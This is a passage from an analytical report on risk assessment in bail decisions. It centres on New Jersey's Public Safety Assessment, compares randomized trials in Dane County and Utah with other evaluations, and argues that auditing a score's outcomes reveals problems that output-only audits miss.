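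Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated set of 1,891 first arrests. The decision-maker's choice differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases when the recommendation was not shown, and in 24.5 percent when it was in the file. The score therefore brought five to six more decisions per 100 into line with the recommendation.

The score led to easier terms for some defendants and harsher terms for others, and these changes nearly cancelled out. The commissioner gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people without a score and 705 of the 948 people with one. The share of mistaken decisions did not change significantly, whether mistakes were measured by missed court dates, new charges or new violent charges.

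Following the recommendation every time would probably have led to worse decisions. In this trial the recommendations were harsher than the commissioner's decisions, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following them would have meant requiring cash bail from many more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. That result reflects Dane County's decision-making framework as much as the PSA. The researchers also had a large language model make the decisions, and it too did worse than the commissioner, but that test was from 2024 and can't show how a current model would do.

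Griffin, Danser and colleagues reported the final results in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found modest shifts toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for new criminal activity, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner had the score and 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less.

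The groups with and without the score did not differ significantly in new charges, new violent charges, missed court dates, days in jail or the measures of racial fairness. In the group with the score, 28 percent of cases led to a new charge, compared with 27 percent in the group without it.

This null result doesn't rule out a small effect. With about 950 people in each group, as in the interim data, chance alone can easily produce a difference of four percentage points in either direction. That is more than the 2.7-point rise in new charges in New Jersey between 2014 and 2017. The full trial ran longer, so its margin of error is presumably narrower, but the published summary doesn't include it.

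### Why better information might not help

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they call guesses. The first is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where rates of missed court dates were surprisingly similar across its failure-to-appear scores. That comparison leaves out people who were never released from jail, and the PSA's other scale separates people much better in New Jersey. But New Jersey has not published rates of missed court dates by score, so its failure-to-appear scores could have the same weakness.

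Their other explanation is that bail hardly affects behavior. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would miss court or face a new charge on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If the score changes the bail decision for 13 of every 100 people who score 5, and 5 percent of those 13 respond to bail, fewer than one of the 100 behaves differently, so even a perfect score could not have done much under these conditions.

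This second explanation applies only partly to New Jersey. A monthly phone call may be as weak a measure as $500 bail, but a detention order is stronger. New Jersey's framework recommends detention with no option of release for everyone who scores 6, and Dane County never tested a recommendation like that.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that county staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the study's final results.

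### A judge who sees the score only half the time

The trial may have understated what the PSA does in a court that always uses it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that people who decide many similar cases try to be consistent. A judge who gets a score in only every other case may therefore settle on a way of working that ignores it.

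In one of their models, a judge starts to follow the score only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60 percent, a trial that puts the score in half the files will find no effect, even though the same judge would follow the score if it were in every file. New Jersey's judges see a score for every defendant with a warrant, as in the second case.

Raji and Liu also consider effects in the opposite direction. A judge may stop responding to the scores after seeing too many high ones or after seeing the tool make mistakes, and a full rollout would expose the judge to more of both.

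The Dane County researchers tried to limit the problem by using only each person's first arrest. An earlier check found no sign that a score in one case affected the next, but such a check would probably miss a settled habit of ignoring scores. A better test would assign whole courts or judges to use the score and others to go without it, but that would need many more judges than Dane County has.

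### Utah, where judges were stricter than the tool

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial by the same group of researchers, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Arnold Ventures partly funded the work. Judges made the first release decision online, without a hearing, using the charges, the officer's account of the arrest and any criminal history they chose to look up. Defendants therefore had almost no way of knowing whether the judge had a score.

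The table compares the two trials. The figures for new charges in Dane County come from the final results, and the rest come from the interim data. The Utah totals are sums and weighted averages of the published figures. They count new arrests or citations within two years.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash recommended | about 64% | about 65% |
| Release without cash ordered, no score | 74.8% | 18.3% |
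| Release without cash ordered, with score | 74.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision departed from recommendation, no score | 30.1% | 57.7% |
| Decision departed from recommendation, with score | 24.5% | 51.7% |
| New charge or arrest, no score | 27% | 16.3% |
| New charge or arrest, with score | 28% | 17.1% |

The tool recommended release without cash for about two-thirds of defendants in both places, but Utah's judges were far stricter than Dane County's commissioner. In each place the score made about six more decisions per 100 match the recommendation. In Utah most of that change was toward release, because the judges had been releasing far fewer defendants without cash than the tool recommended. The increase from 18.3 to 23.6 percent is much too large to be due to chance.

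Utah's judges departed from the recommendation more often than they followed it, even when they had the score. The direction of the PSA's effect seems to depend on how judges decide without it, and the effect is modest in both places.

The rate of new arrests was 0.8 percentage points higher with the score. With about 5,000 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 2.3. Immigration officials or another court may also still hold a person who is released without cash bail.

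Imai and colleagues argue that a judge needs to know whether bail would change what a person does, but a risk score predicts only what the person will do if released without bail. Two people can have the same 40 percent chance of a new arrest, and bail might prevent an arrest for one and make no difference for the other. For some people, bail could make a new arrest more likely, for example by causing them to lose a job. A judge who sees only the score can't tell these people apart.

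Whether Utah's extra releases were an improvement therefore depends partly on values. The more harm someone thinks cash bail does to people who would have stayed out of trouble without it, the better the decisions made with the PSA look. Someone who cares mostly about new arrests has little reason to prefer either group's decisions.

### Kentucky, where the effect faded

Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in 2011, two years before it switched to the PSA. Judges had to consider the score, and release without money bail became the default for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could still set money bail if they gave a reason.

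The economist Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges immediately changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Over the next few years, the judges drifted back toward their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests rose somewhat, and racial disparities in detention did not change once Stevenson accounted for regional differences in trends.

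Her study compares the periods before and after a law, so it has some of the same difficulty as New Jersey in separating the tool's effect from the effects of other changes. The law introduced a default as well as a duty to look at the score, and the score was not the PSA. But if the default and the duty together produced only a small and temporary rise in releases, it is hard to believe that the information in the score had a large effect by itself.

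Unlike judges in Kentucky, New Jersey's judges could not return to money bail, and the state's drop in long jail stays lasted through the end of 2017. The two states differ in many other ways, but this contrast suggests that the limits on money bail shortened stays more than the score did.

In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright studied how Kentucky's judges responded to the default. Judges were more likely to override it for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the new default more readily, which widened the statewide racial gap even where individual judges treated both groups alike.

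Suppose the tool recommends release without money bail for 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and judges override it for 40 of the Black defendants and 30 of the white defendants. Then 60 Black and 70 white defendants get the recommended release, even though the recommendations were the same for both groups. New Jersey's judges must write down their reasons when they depart from a recommendation, so the state has records it could use for a similar study.

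### Mecklenburg County, where the change came before the score

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, adopted the PSA in June 2014. Since 2011 it had used a different tool that required staff to interview the defendant. MDRC's study of the county therefore measures the effect of switching from one score to another, along with the training and new policies that came with the switch.

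Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of method as MDRC's New Jersey study, with January 2012 through May 2014 as the baseline. Their data cover 93,950 cases through the end of 2015. From the baseline trend, they predicted that 36.9 percent of defendants would be released on their own recognizance in December 2014, and 46.6 percent were.

The accounts differ on what fell in return. The MDRC researchers say that detention fell from a predicted 51.1 percent to 40.4 percent. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* describes the same 21 percent drop as a decline in bail setting. The two measures differ because some people pay their bail and are released.

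Fewer defendants pleaded guilty, and there was no evidence of a change in court appearance or new charges. Racial disparities did not change, although Black defendants were more likely than others to get high scores.

Most of the change happened when a magistrate saw the defendant just after the arrest, before staff had completed the PSA report for the first appearance before a judge. The magistrates had therefore become more lenient without the report. The MDRC researchers conclude that access to the score could have had at most a small effect on release conditions. They don't attribute the rest of the change to any single cause, but the county was also training magistrates and judges in pretrial practice, and its leadership changed soon afterward.

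Arnold Ventures reports that the policies did not appear to affect the average number of people awaiting trial in jail, and that detention fell most among people who would have stayed for one or two days. Avoiding a short stay matters to the person but does little to reduce the jail's population. If 1,000 people a year each avoid two days, the jail holds five or six fewer people on an average day.

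The Mecklenburg researchers did not test their estimates for statistical significance, because the figures had varied too much before the switch. Their best evidence is the order of events within each case, which doesn't depend on the forecast. This argument is weaker for New Jersey, where police may already have a preliminary score when they decide whether to seek a warrant.

### Why judges go their own way

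Judges may change few decisions in response to the score because they already know most of the facts behind it. In Multnomah County, Oregon, judicial officers report weighing missed court dates, arrests, convictions and time in jail when they set conditions. Most of these are also inputs to the PSA. A score built from facts a judge has already read can make the judge more consistent, but it can't add much new information.

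Consistency could matter a great deal in principle. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review a simulation in which an algorithm replaced judges' bail decisions. The algorithm could have cut crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. The judges tended to give too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people with minor charges and held low-risk people with serious ones.

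Those gains assume that the algorithm's recommendations are always followed. When judges can overrule the tool, the result depends on whether they do so in the right cases. In another study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm. These better-performing judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

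New Jersey's framework often lets the charge decide the recommendation, so it may leave less room for releasing more low-risk people. It would guard against releasing a high-risk person with a serious charge, but it could reinforce the habit of holding low-risk people because of what the police say they did.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also find no sign that judges defer too much to the tools. In Virginia, where judges got a risk score at sentencing, the score's influence shrank over time.

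An older analysis in the review, which pooled 22 observational studies, gives a larger figure: the odds of incarceration were 37 percent lower with a risk tool. At those odds, a jailing rate of 20 percent without a tool would fall to about 14 percent with one. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and places often adopt a tool at the same time as other policies meant to reduce jailing. The Dane County trial, which avoids this overlap with other policies, found no change in days in jail.

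More PSA studies have appeared since, but many audit the accuracy of the scores rather than the outcomes of using them. For example, PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) examines the scores of 4,570 cases in South Dakota, and Multnomah County published a validation in January 2026.

### A plausible range for New Jersey

The two trials allow a rough estimate of how much the score affected decisions in New Jersey's detention hearings. In each trial, about six more decisions per 100 matched the recommendation with the score than without it. If the same happened at the 19,366 hearings that prosecutors requested in 2017, the score changed the result for about 1,200 people.

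The score could have reduced the number of people in jail on a typical day by at most about 700. This estimate assumes that all 1,200 went home because of the score and that each would otherwise have spent 220 days in jail, a generous figure for the average stay in 2018. The pretrial population fell by 2,125 between 1 January 2017 and the end of 2018, so the score would account for at most a third of that fall, or about a sixth of the fall since the end of 2015.

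The real effect was probably much smaller, because the changes in judges' decisions are unlikely to have all gone one way. In Dane County they cancelled out almost exactly. In New Jersey they could even have added to the jail population. Judges there detained people on only about half of the gun charges that bring an automatic recommendation against release, which suggests they were more lenient than the framework, at least in those cases. If the tool moved such judges toward its recommendations, detention would increase. A reasonable range for the effect on judges is from a small increase in the jail population to a decrease of several hundred people.

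This estimate could be too low if, as Raji and Liu suspect, judges respond more to a score they see in every case. It also covers only judges, and none of these studies tested what happens when police use a score to choose between a summons and a warrant, or when prosecutors decide against filing a motion because of a low score. Those effects could be larger, especially on who spends a night or two in jail, because the Attorney General's guidelines tied the use of warrants to specific scores.

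Police use of the scores still probably doesn't explain most of the fall in long jail stays. By the end of 2017, officers were seeking warrants nearly as often as the earlier trend predicted, but stays of 10 and 30 days remained well below their own earlier trend. If fewer warrants had been the main cause, long stays should have risen again as warrants did.

The score probably had almost no effect on the rate of new charges. Even if it had raised the rate among defendants with warrants by 2.3 points, the top of the plausible range from Utah, the statewide rate would have risen by only about 0.7 points, because 31 percent of New Jersey's defendants had a warrant in 2017. That is roughly a quarter of the recorded increase.

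## Does the record show what output-only audits miss?

The PSA probably caused only a small part of the change in New Jersey, so the state's outcome figures are a poor measure of the score. They are more useful for identifying what an auditor would have missed by examining only scores or recommendations. That auditor would have missed much of how police and judges used the tool, but could have caught some problems sooner than one tracking outcomes.

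### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on output audits runs as follows:

1. An output audit ends with the scores or recommendations.
2. In New Jersey, results that people cared about changed, or failed to change, while the PSA's formula stayed the same.
3. Nobody could have worked out those results from the scores.
4. An output audit would therefore have missed them.

### How much an output audit can cover

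An output audit ends with the output by definition, but auditors can define "output" broadly or narrowly. Hassan Travis's scores made him look safe, but an auditor who also examined the DMF's recommendations would have found him among the people it recommends holding in jail.

Auditors can also test a formula on invented defendants. Running two of them through the PSA's public points table is enough to show that one pending charge adds the same points as five. The reconvened Joint Committee on Criminal Justice pointed this out in 2023. The state Supreme Court had already acted on it in 2017, without waiting for years of outcome data, by adding the DMF rule that recommends against release for anyone who already has two separate arrests with charges pending.

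A close reading of the formula therefore exposed a real weakness in the reform's first year. It could not show whether the repair worked.

### The same formula with different results

Results changed while the formula stayed fixed. Warrants became more common after the Attorney General lowered the threshold for seeking one, and the pretrial jail population fell to 4,217 before climbing back above 7,000. Other results barely changed. Nine years into CJR, *Justice Reform in New Jersey* (Koblitz and Nkrumah, 2026) still described the racial disparity in the state's jails as "extreme".

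Several of these changes only weakly support the argument, because their causes had little to do with the tool. The pandemic stopped jury trials, and video hearings made it easier to attend court. An audit of a risk score isn't designed to detect either effect. The DMF also changed in 2017 and 2022, so the recommendations were not fixed even though the formula was.

Comparing counties within one year avoids both problems. In 2022 every county had the same formula, framework and law, but the Joint Committee on Criminal Justice found large differences in what happened to defendants. The last two rows of this table come from dividing the committee's figures.

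| 2022 | Passaic County | Ocean County |
|---|---|---|
| People with a warrant | 2,831 | 1,872 |
| Detention motions | 995 | 935 |
| Detention orders | 636 | 234 |
| Orders as a share of motions | 64% | 25% |
| Orders as a share of people with a warrant | 22% | 13% |

Prosecutors in Ocean County asked for detention in half of warrant cases, compared with 35 percent in Passaic, so Ocean's prosecutors may have brought weaker cases. That would help explain the gap in the fourth row but not the fifth. Passaic's defendants could also have been riskier, and comparing the two counties' scores would help show whether they were. The committee thought that crime patterns might not fully explain the differences between counties, and recommended more training for police, prosecutors and judges.

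### What the scores could not reveal

The committee's best evidence against relying on outputs concerns the 2017 fix for people with several open cases. The committee's researchers identified 7,258 people who were arrested in 2021 while they had charges pending from at least two earlier arrests, and who were then released. The preliminary PSA would have recommended a warrant for all of them, but police gave 4,894 (67.4 percent) a summons.

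In two-thirds of the 7,258 cases where a warrant was recommended, the person went home with no monitoring and no chance of a detention hearing. An auditor who looked only at the outputs would have counted 7,258 recommendations and concluded that the repair was working.

The 67.4 percent is too high an estimate for everyone with two open arrests, because it leaves out people whom judges detained. Even if all 6,817 detention orders that judges issued in 2021 were for people with two open arrests, about 35 percent of the whole group would still have received a summons. The consequences were also smaller than they sound, because 3,015 of the 4,894 people had charges for which the law does not allow detention. For them, a warrant would have meant a night or two in jail and then monitoring.

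The committee took the figures as a sign of "inconsistent adherence" to the guidelines. But officers may never have seen the recommendation, since they can issue a summons without running a score, and the researchers calculated these scores afterward. Police fingerprinted 94.2 percent of defendants in December 2018 and 90.5 percent in December 2022, and the committee thought the drop might mean that officers were using the preliminary PSA less.

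In June 2022, the legislature required automatic recommendations against release in gun cases. Prosecutors then sought detention for 85.6 percent of the affected defendants, and judges granted 66.8 percent of the motions they decided. Both rates were only slightly higher than before, according to the committee's preliminary data. One reason may be that the DMF had been recommending against release for many gun charges since 2017. An auditor who saw only the new rule could easily have expected a much larger effect.

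The racial gap supports the argument less well. A comparison of scores by race in 2016 would probably have shown higher scores for Black defendants, because most of the points come from criminal records. An auditor could have correctly warned that the new system would not close the gap. But the scores would not have shown how large the gap would be, or that most of it arises before a judge sees the case.

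The conclusion therefore holds for time in jail and for how officials used the recommendations, and only partly for racial disparity.

### Whether outcomes are the right test of a score

New Jersey's record measures the outcomes of the whole reform, so it can't support a judgment about the score itself.

Even a randomized trial does not test a score in isolation. The PSA had different effects in Utah and Dane County, so a good result in one place is limited evidence about another. A court would also have to repeat the test after a major change to its framework.

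Outcomes can't settle every complaint either. In Travis's appeal, the state Supreme Court was interpreting the law, so proof that charge-based recommendations reduced crime would not have changed what the law required.

A more defensible claim is that the decision to use a score should be judged by its outcomes, and the score's predictions by their accuracy. A court needs to know both how accurate the score is and what happens when it is used.

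### Objections to outcome audits

New Jersey's outcomes do reflect the whole package of reforms, but that matters less to a legislature deciding whether to keep the package. The state could easily measure the effects of later changes separately. When the courts added new burglary offenses to the DMF in November 2024, they could have started in a randomly chosen half of the counties and compared detention rates between the two halves for six months. The Judiciary would then have had an answer when legislators asked in 2026 how well their amendments had worked.

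Outcome data also arrive late. New Jersey published its comparison of 2014 and 2017 in April 2019, and its figures on people arrested in 2023 in January 2026. An output audit can be done before anyone uses the score.

Some outcomes are available much faster, though. The New Jersey Judiciary publishes preliminary counts of release and detention decisions by county for periods as short as six months. A court could review jail stays every month and missed hearings every quarter, and wait two years only for new charges. The delay also matters less for the PSA, whose weights have stayed the same for years, than for a model that its developer retrains every year, because a newer version of that model is in use by the time the results arrive.

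Critics object that arrest data reflect policing as well as behavior. In *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains* (O'Sullivan, 2019), Shalom says the state should consider removing marijuana cases from the PSA. The article cites an ACLU-NJ report that found Black residents were three times as likely as white residents to be arrested on marijuana charges in 2013, despite similar use.

This objection is a serious problem for any audit that relies on new charges, but it also applies to output audits, because past policing shapes the criminal records used to calculate the scores. Outcome auditors can at least use other measures. Days in jail and missed hearings come from jail and court records, and the studies of gun deaths and killings of women did not depend on charges. All of these measures are imperfect, since police decide who enters the system, but they do not all have the same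 bias.

Conflicts of interest are harder to dismiss, because the court system both runs the PSA and does most of the auditing. When legislators asked about the tool in 2026, the New Jersey Judiciary cited a review by its own research team that found the PSA was "operating as designed". In an undated brochure, the Judiciary calls the PSA's factors "bias-free", although the Chief Justice's committee asked for research to reduce racial disparities in the tool.

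Arnold Ventures funded both the PSA and MDRC's evaluation. MDRC's press release for the evaluation, *Study Finds New Jersey's Pretrial Reform Shows Early Signs*, lists an Arnold Ventures employee as its first media contact and quotes the foundation's vice president praising a "historic reform". It also states that the pretrial jail population fell 43.9 percent from January 2015 to January 2018, with "no uptick in pretrial crime rates". The Judiciary's first report put the fall between those dates at 35 percent. The larger figure is close to the fall from the end of 2015 to the end of 2018. The courts' figures also showed a small rise in new charges.

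The studies' claims are more measured than the publicity. MDRC's findings on race and on Mecklenburg County were not favorable to the PSA, and neither were the results of the Utah trial, which Arnold Ventures partly funded. A funder that suppressed unwelcome results would not have let those findings appear. A funder could still influence which questions researchers ask, so outsiders need access to the data. Some outsiders can also collect their own. For *Detention or Dissent*, Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) observed virtual detention hearings in a single New Jersey courtroom to study when judges depart from the PSA.

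Outcome audits are a poor way to find errors in one person's file. Statewide rates of missed court dates would never have revealed the mistake in Jonathan Mercedes's scores. The police version of the score has a similar weakness, because it uses only New Jersey records. Someone with three violent convictions in Pennsylvania and none in New Jersey could look like a first offender to the arresting officer. The Joint Committee asked for fuller out-of-state information in the packet officers receive.

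A New York-style output audit would also miss these errors, because it compares only group averages. To find them, an auditor has to draw a random sample of files, check each fact against the original records and recalculate the score. If 3 of 200 sampled scores were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 1.5 percent, and the court could correct those three before the next hearing. Defendants also need a chance to challenge their own scores, because a sample will miss most mistakes.

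### What became of the 31 recommendations

Good outcome data help only if someone acts on them. Rabner reconvened the Joint Committee in early 2023 to study the problems that built up during the pandemic. The committee made 31 recommendations in its report that June. Many were for training, and two were for research on the PSA's accuracy or its racial disparities. None was for a specific change to the formula.

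The committee wanted defendants who had complied for six months to be eligible for lighter monitoring, and a 2026 directive has since set rules for moving people to a lower level. The committee also wanted a clearer preliminary PSA that the computer system would generate automatically for police. The New Jersey Judiciary later announced changes to the preliminary PSA in *Directive #22-23*, and these may have met part of that request.

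The committee's request for more staff has had little visible effect. New Jersey had 94 monitored people for each authorized Pretrial Services position in January 2020 and 118 in February 2023. In January 2025, each staff member still had an average of 115. The program's $22 million budget came to about $480 per person monitored, compared with about $4,300 in the federal pretrial program in New Jersey. The New Jersey Judiciary later reported an annual state appropriation of $24.2 million, or roughly $530 per person at the January 2025 caseload.

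Other proposals needed new laws. The committee wanted Pretrial Services to recommend revoking release for anyone arrested on a warrant who already has two open arrests. It also wanted to let judges offer treatment instead of jail after a revocation. The New Jersey Senate Judiciary Committee's *Committee Meeting of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2024) records a hearing on the legislative recommendations that March, nine months after the report.

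The state acted quickly on car theft, relying on some of its weakest data. The Joint Committee could not reliably separate car thefts from other thefts because New Jersey had no distinct charge for them. It still recommended making a warrant the presumed choice in car theft cases and having prosecutors presumptively seek detention in repeat cases. The legislature went further in 2023 by removing the presumption of release for some repeat cases. The New Jersey Institute for Social Justice, an advocacy group with a member on the committee, opposed a bill on detention for car theft. Its *Testimony Opposed to A5189 S3777* (2023) argued that car theft was already falling and that legislators should review the committee's report before changing the law.

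The PSA research has produced few public results. The Judiciary's report covering 2022 to 2024 mentions the 31 recommendations but checks the PSA the same way earlier reports did. The courts may have studied the committee's questions and decided to leave the formula alone, which would be reasonable if the evidence supported it, but outsiders can't tell without published results.

A New Jersey bill from January 2026, A485, would require the risk assessment to count past and present firearm charges, according to BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service. Its stated purpose is to urge the Judiciary to reassess the PSA's risk factors. The bill draws on a report from a state investigative commission, according to LegiPlex's *Requires public safety risk assessment to include additional consideration for firearms* (2026).

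The courts could test the idea with records they already have by comparing people with the same PSA scores, with and without gun charges. If those with gun charges are more often charged with violence after release, the formula is leaving out useful information. The committee's list of research topics did not include guns, even though police, prosecutors and at least one grieving family had complained about this gap in the formula since 2017.

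### A killing, and a lawsuit against the developer

The family's complaint reached federal court in *June Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation* (District of New Jersey, 2019). According to the lawsuit, state police arrested Jules Black on 5 April 2017 for having a gun despite a felony conviction. A court released Black the next day without money bail, allegedly because of a low PSA score. Three days later, Black allegedly murdered 26-year-old Christian Rodgers.

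Rodgers's mother, June, sued the foundation under New Jersey's product liability law, which makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. She argued that the PSA was defective because it left out risk factors such as gun possession.

The trial court dismissed the case in June 2019 for two reasons. First, it held that the PSA is not a product, because it is not a physical object or anything similar and the foundation does not distribute it commercially. The court treated it instead as information and guidance, which the First Amendment protects as speech. Second, it held that Rodgers had not plausibly shown that the score caused her son's death, because a judge has to consider other evidence and can reject the recommendation.

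The appeals court agreed in March 2020 that the PSA is not a product. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, Judge Krause (2020) wrote that the law covers defective products, "not … anything that causes harm or fails to achieve its purpose". The court did not go on to consider whether the score had caused the death.

The ruling leaves other developers with some uncertainty. It is not binding precedent, and the federal judges were predicting how New Jersey's highest court would rule. A company that sells its score could not rely on the point about commercial distribution, although it could still argue that a score is information. The decision also covered only product liability law.

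The trial court's reasoning about causation raises the same difficulty as an outcome audit. To show that the score caused the release, Rodgers would have had to prove that the court would have detained Black without it, which a judge could do only if a prosecutor had filed a detention motion. Even if the average rate of new charges is low, the score may have done harm in this case, but a single case, however terrible, can't establish how often a score changes decisions. If judges' discretion generally protects developers from liability, lawsuits give developers little reason to track outcomes, so the courts that use the score have to do it.

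### Wisconsin's dropout scores

A Wisconsin school program is a test of whether the lesson applies outside criminal justice. From 2012 to 2023, the state used the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to predict whether middle school students would graduate from high school on time. DEWS labeled each student low, moderate or high risk based on more than 40 facts, including test scores, race and family income. Schools could then offer tutoring or counseling to the students who seemed to need it most.

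The scores did well in an accuracy audit. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined four groups of eighth graders, about 215,000 in all. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk and fewer than 70 percent of high-risk students. The AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people, was 0.80.

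To measure whether the labels helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. Students whose predicted chance of graduating was slightly below about 75.5 percent got a high-risk label, and those slightly above it got a moderate-risk label. Two students at 75.4 and 75.6 percent are nearly alike apart from the label, so if the high-risk label brings useful help, the student with the lower score should become more likely to graduate.

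Perdomo and colleagues estimated that changing a student's DEWS label from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so DEWS may have helped these students a great deal or not at all. The estimate applies only to students near the cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

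*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that nobody had systematically recorded what schools did with the scores, which is partly why the study can't explain why the effect was so uncertain. Schools may have lacked the money or guidance to help students. An earlier federal experiment with 73 schools, which Perdomo and colleagues review, also found little benefit. After a year, schools with an early warning system had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades.

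An output audit could also have misjudged how DEWS treated different races. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80 percent, DEWS predicted a chance of about 35 percent for white students and about 60 percent for nonwhite students. A school that helped students in order of predicted risk would have reached white students before equally at-risk nonwhite students. An auditor couldn't detect this by counting high-risk labels by race, because those counts don't include who later graduated.

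The researchers' larger criticism is that Wisconsin may not have needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. According to the study, information about schools and districts alone would have picked out students for help about as effectively. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also give the state a more practical way to improve graduation rates, by sending money to the schools that most needed it. The study's finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are, and the researchers warn against applying it to a place such as New York City.

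Wisconsin's experience supports checking outcomes as well as accuracy, in a setting where a high score was supposed to bring help instead of jail. Checking was also easier there because the state could see whether every student graduated, including those who got no help, while New Jersey can't learn how detained people would have behaved if released.

New Jersey could not easily copy the method because the PSA's points are too coarse. A defendant with 2 points for new criminal activity and one with 3 may differ in something as important as a pending charge, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the score. Randomized trials, such as the one in Utah whose results came out in 2026, remain the better model for bail.

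### What made New Jersey's record possible

New Jersey had four things that an organization needs for a useful outcome audit, though each had gaps.

| What New Jersey had | What researchers could do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Figures from before the reform | Compare 2017 with 2014 and with the trend since 2009 | Researchers had trouble matching people in the 2014 records |
| Linked police, court and jail records | Follow a person from arrest to release to a later charge | Expungement removes cases from the data |
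| A public formula with fixed weights | Calculate scores for people who never had one, including those arrested in 2014 | A recalculated score can hide a staff error |
| A duty to report every year | Track results across several years | The law does not specifically require outcome figures |

An employer that buys a hiring score may have no records of how recruiters chose candidates before, and it rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed. The vendor may keep the formula secret or change it without notice. Wisconsin trained new models every year, so anyone evaluating its scores needed each year's predictions, not just the latest version of the software.

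Some of these gaps would be easy to close. An organization can save records of the decisions made in the year before it starts using a score, and keep a copy of every version of the model. It should also record what officials did after seeing each score, which Wisconsin did not do systematically. A court that has to expunge cases could first add them to anonymous yearly totals, if the law permits.

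New Jersey also lacked a group of similar defendants whose judges did not have the score. Now that every judge has it, the state would have to withhold it in some cases to measure its effect.
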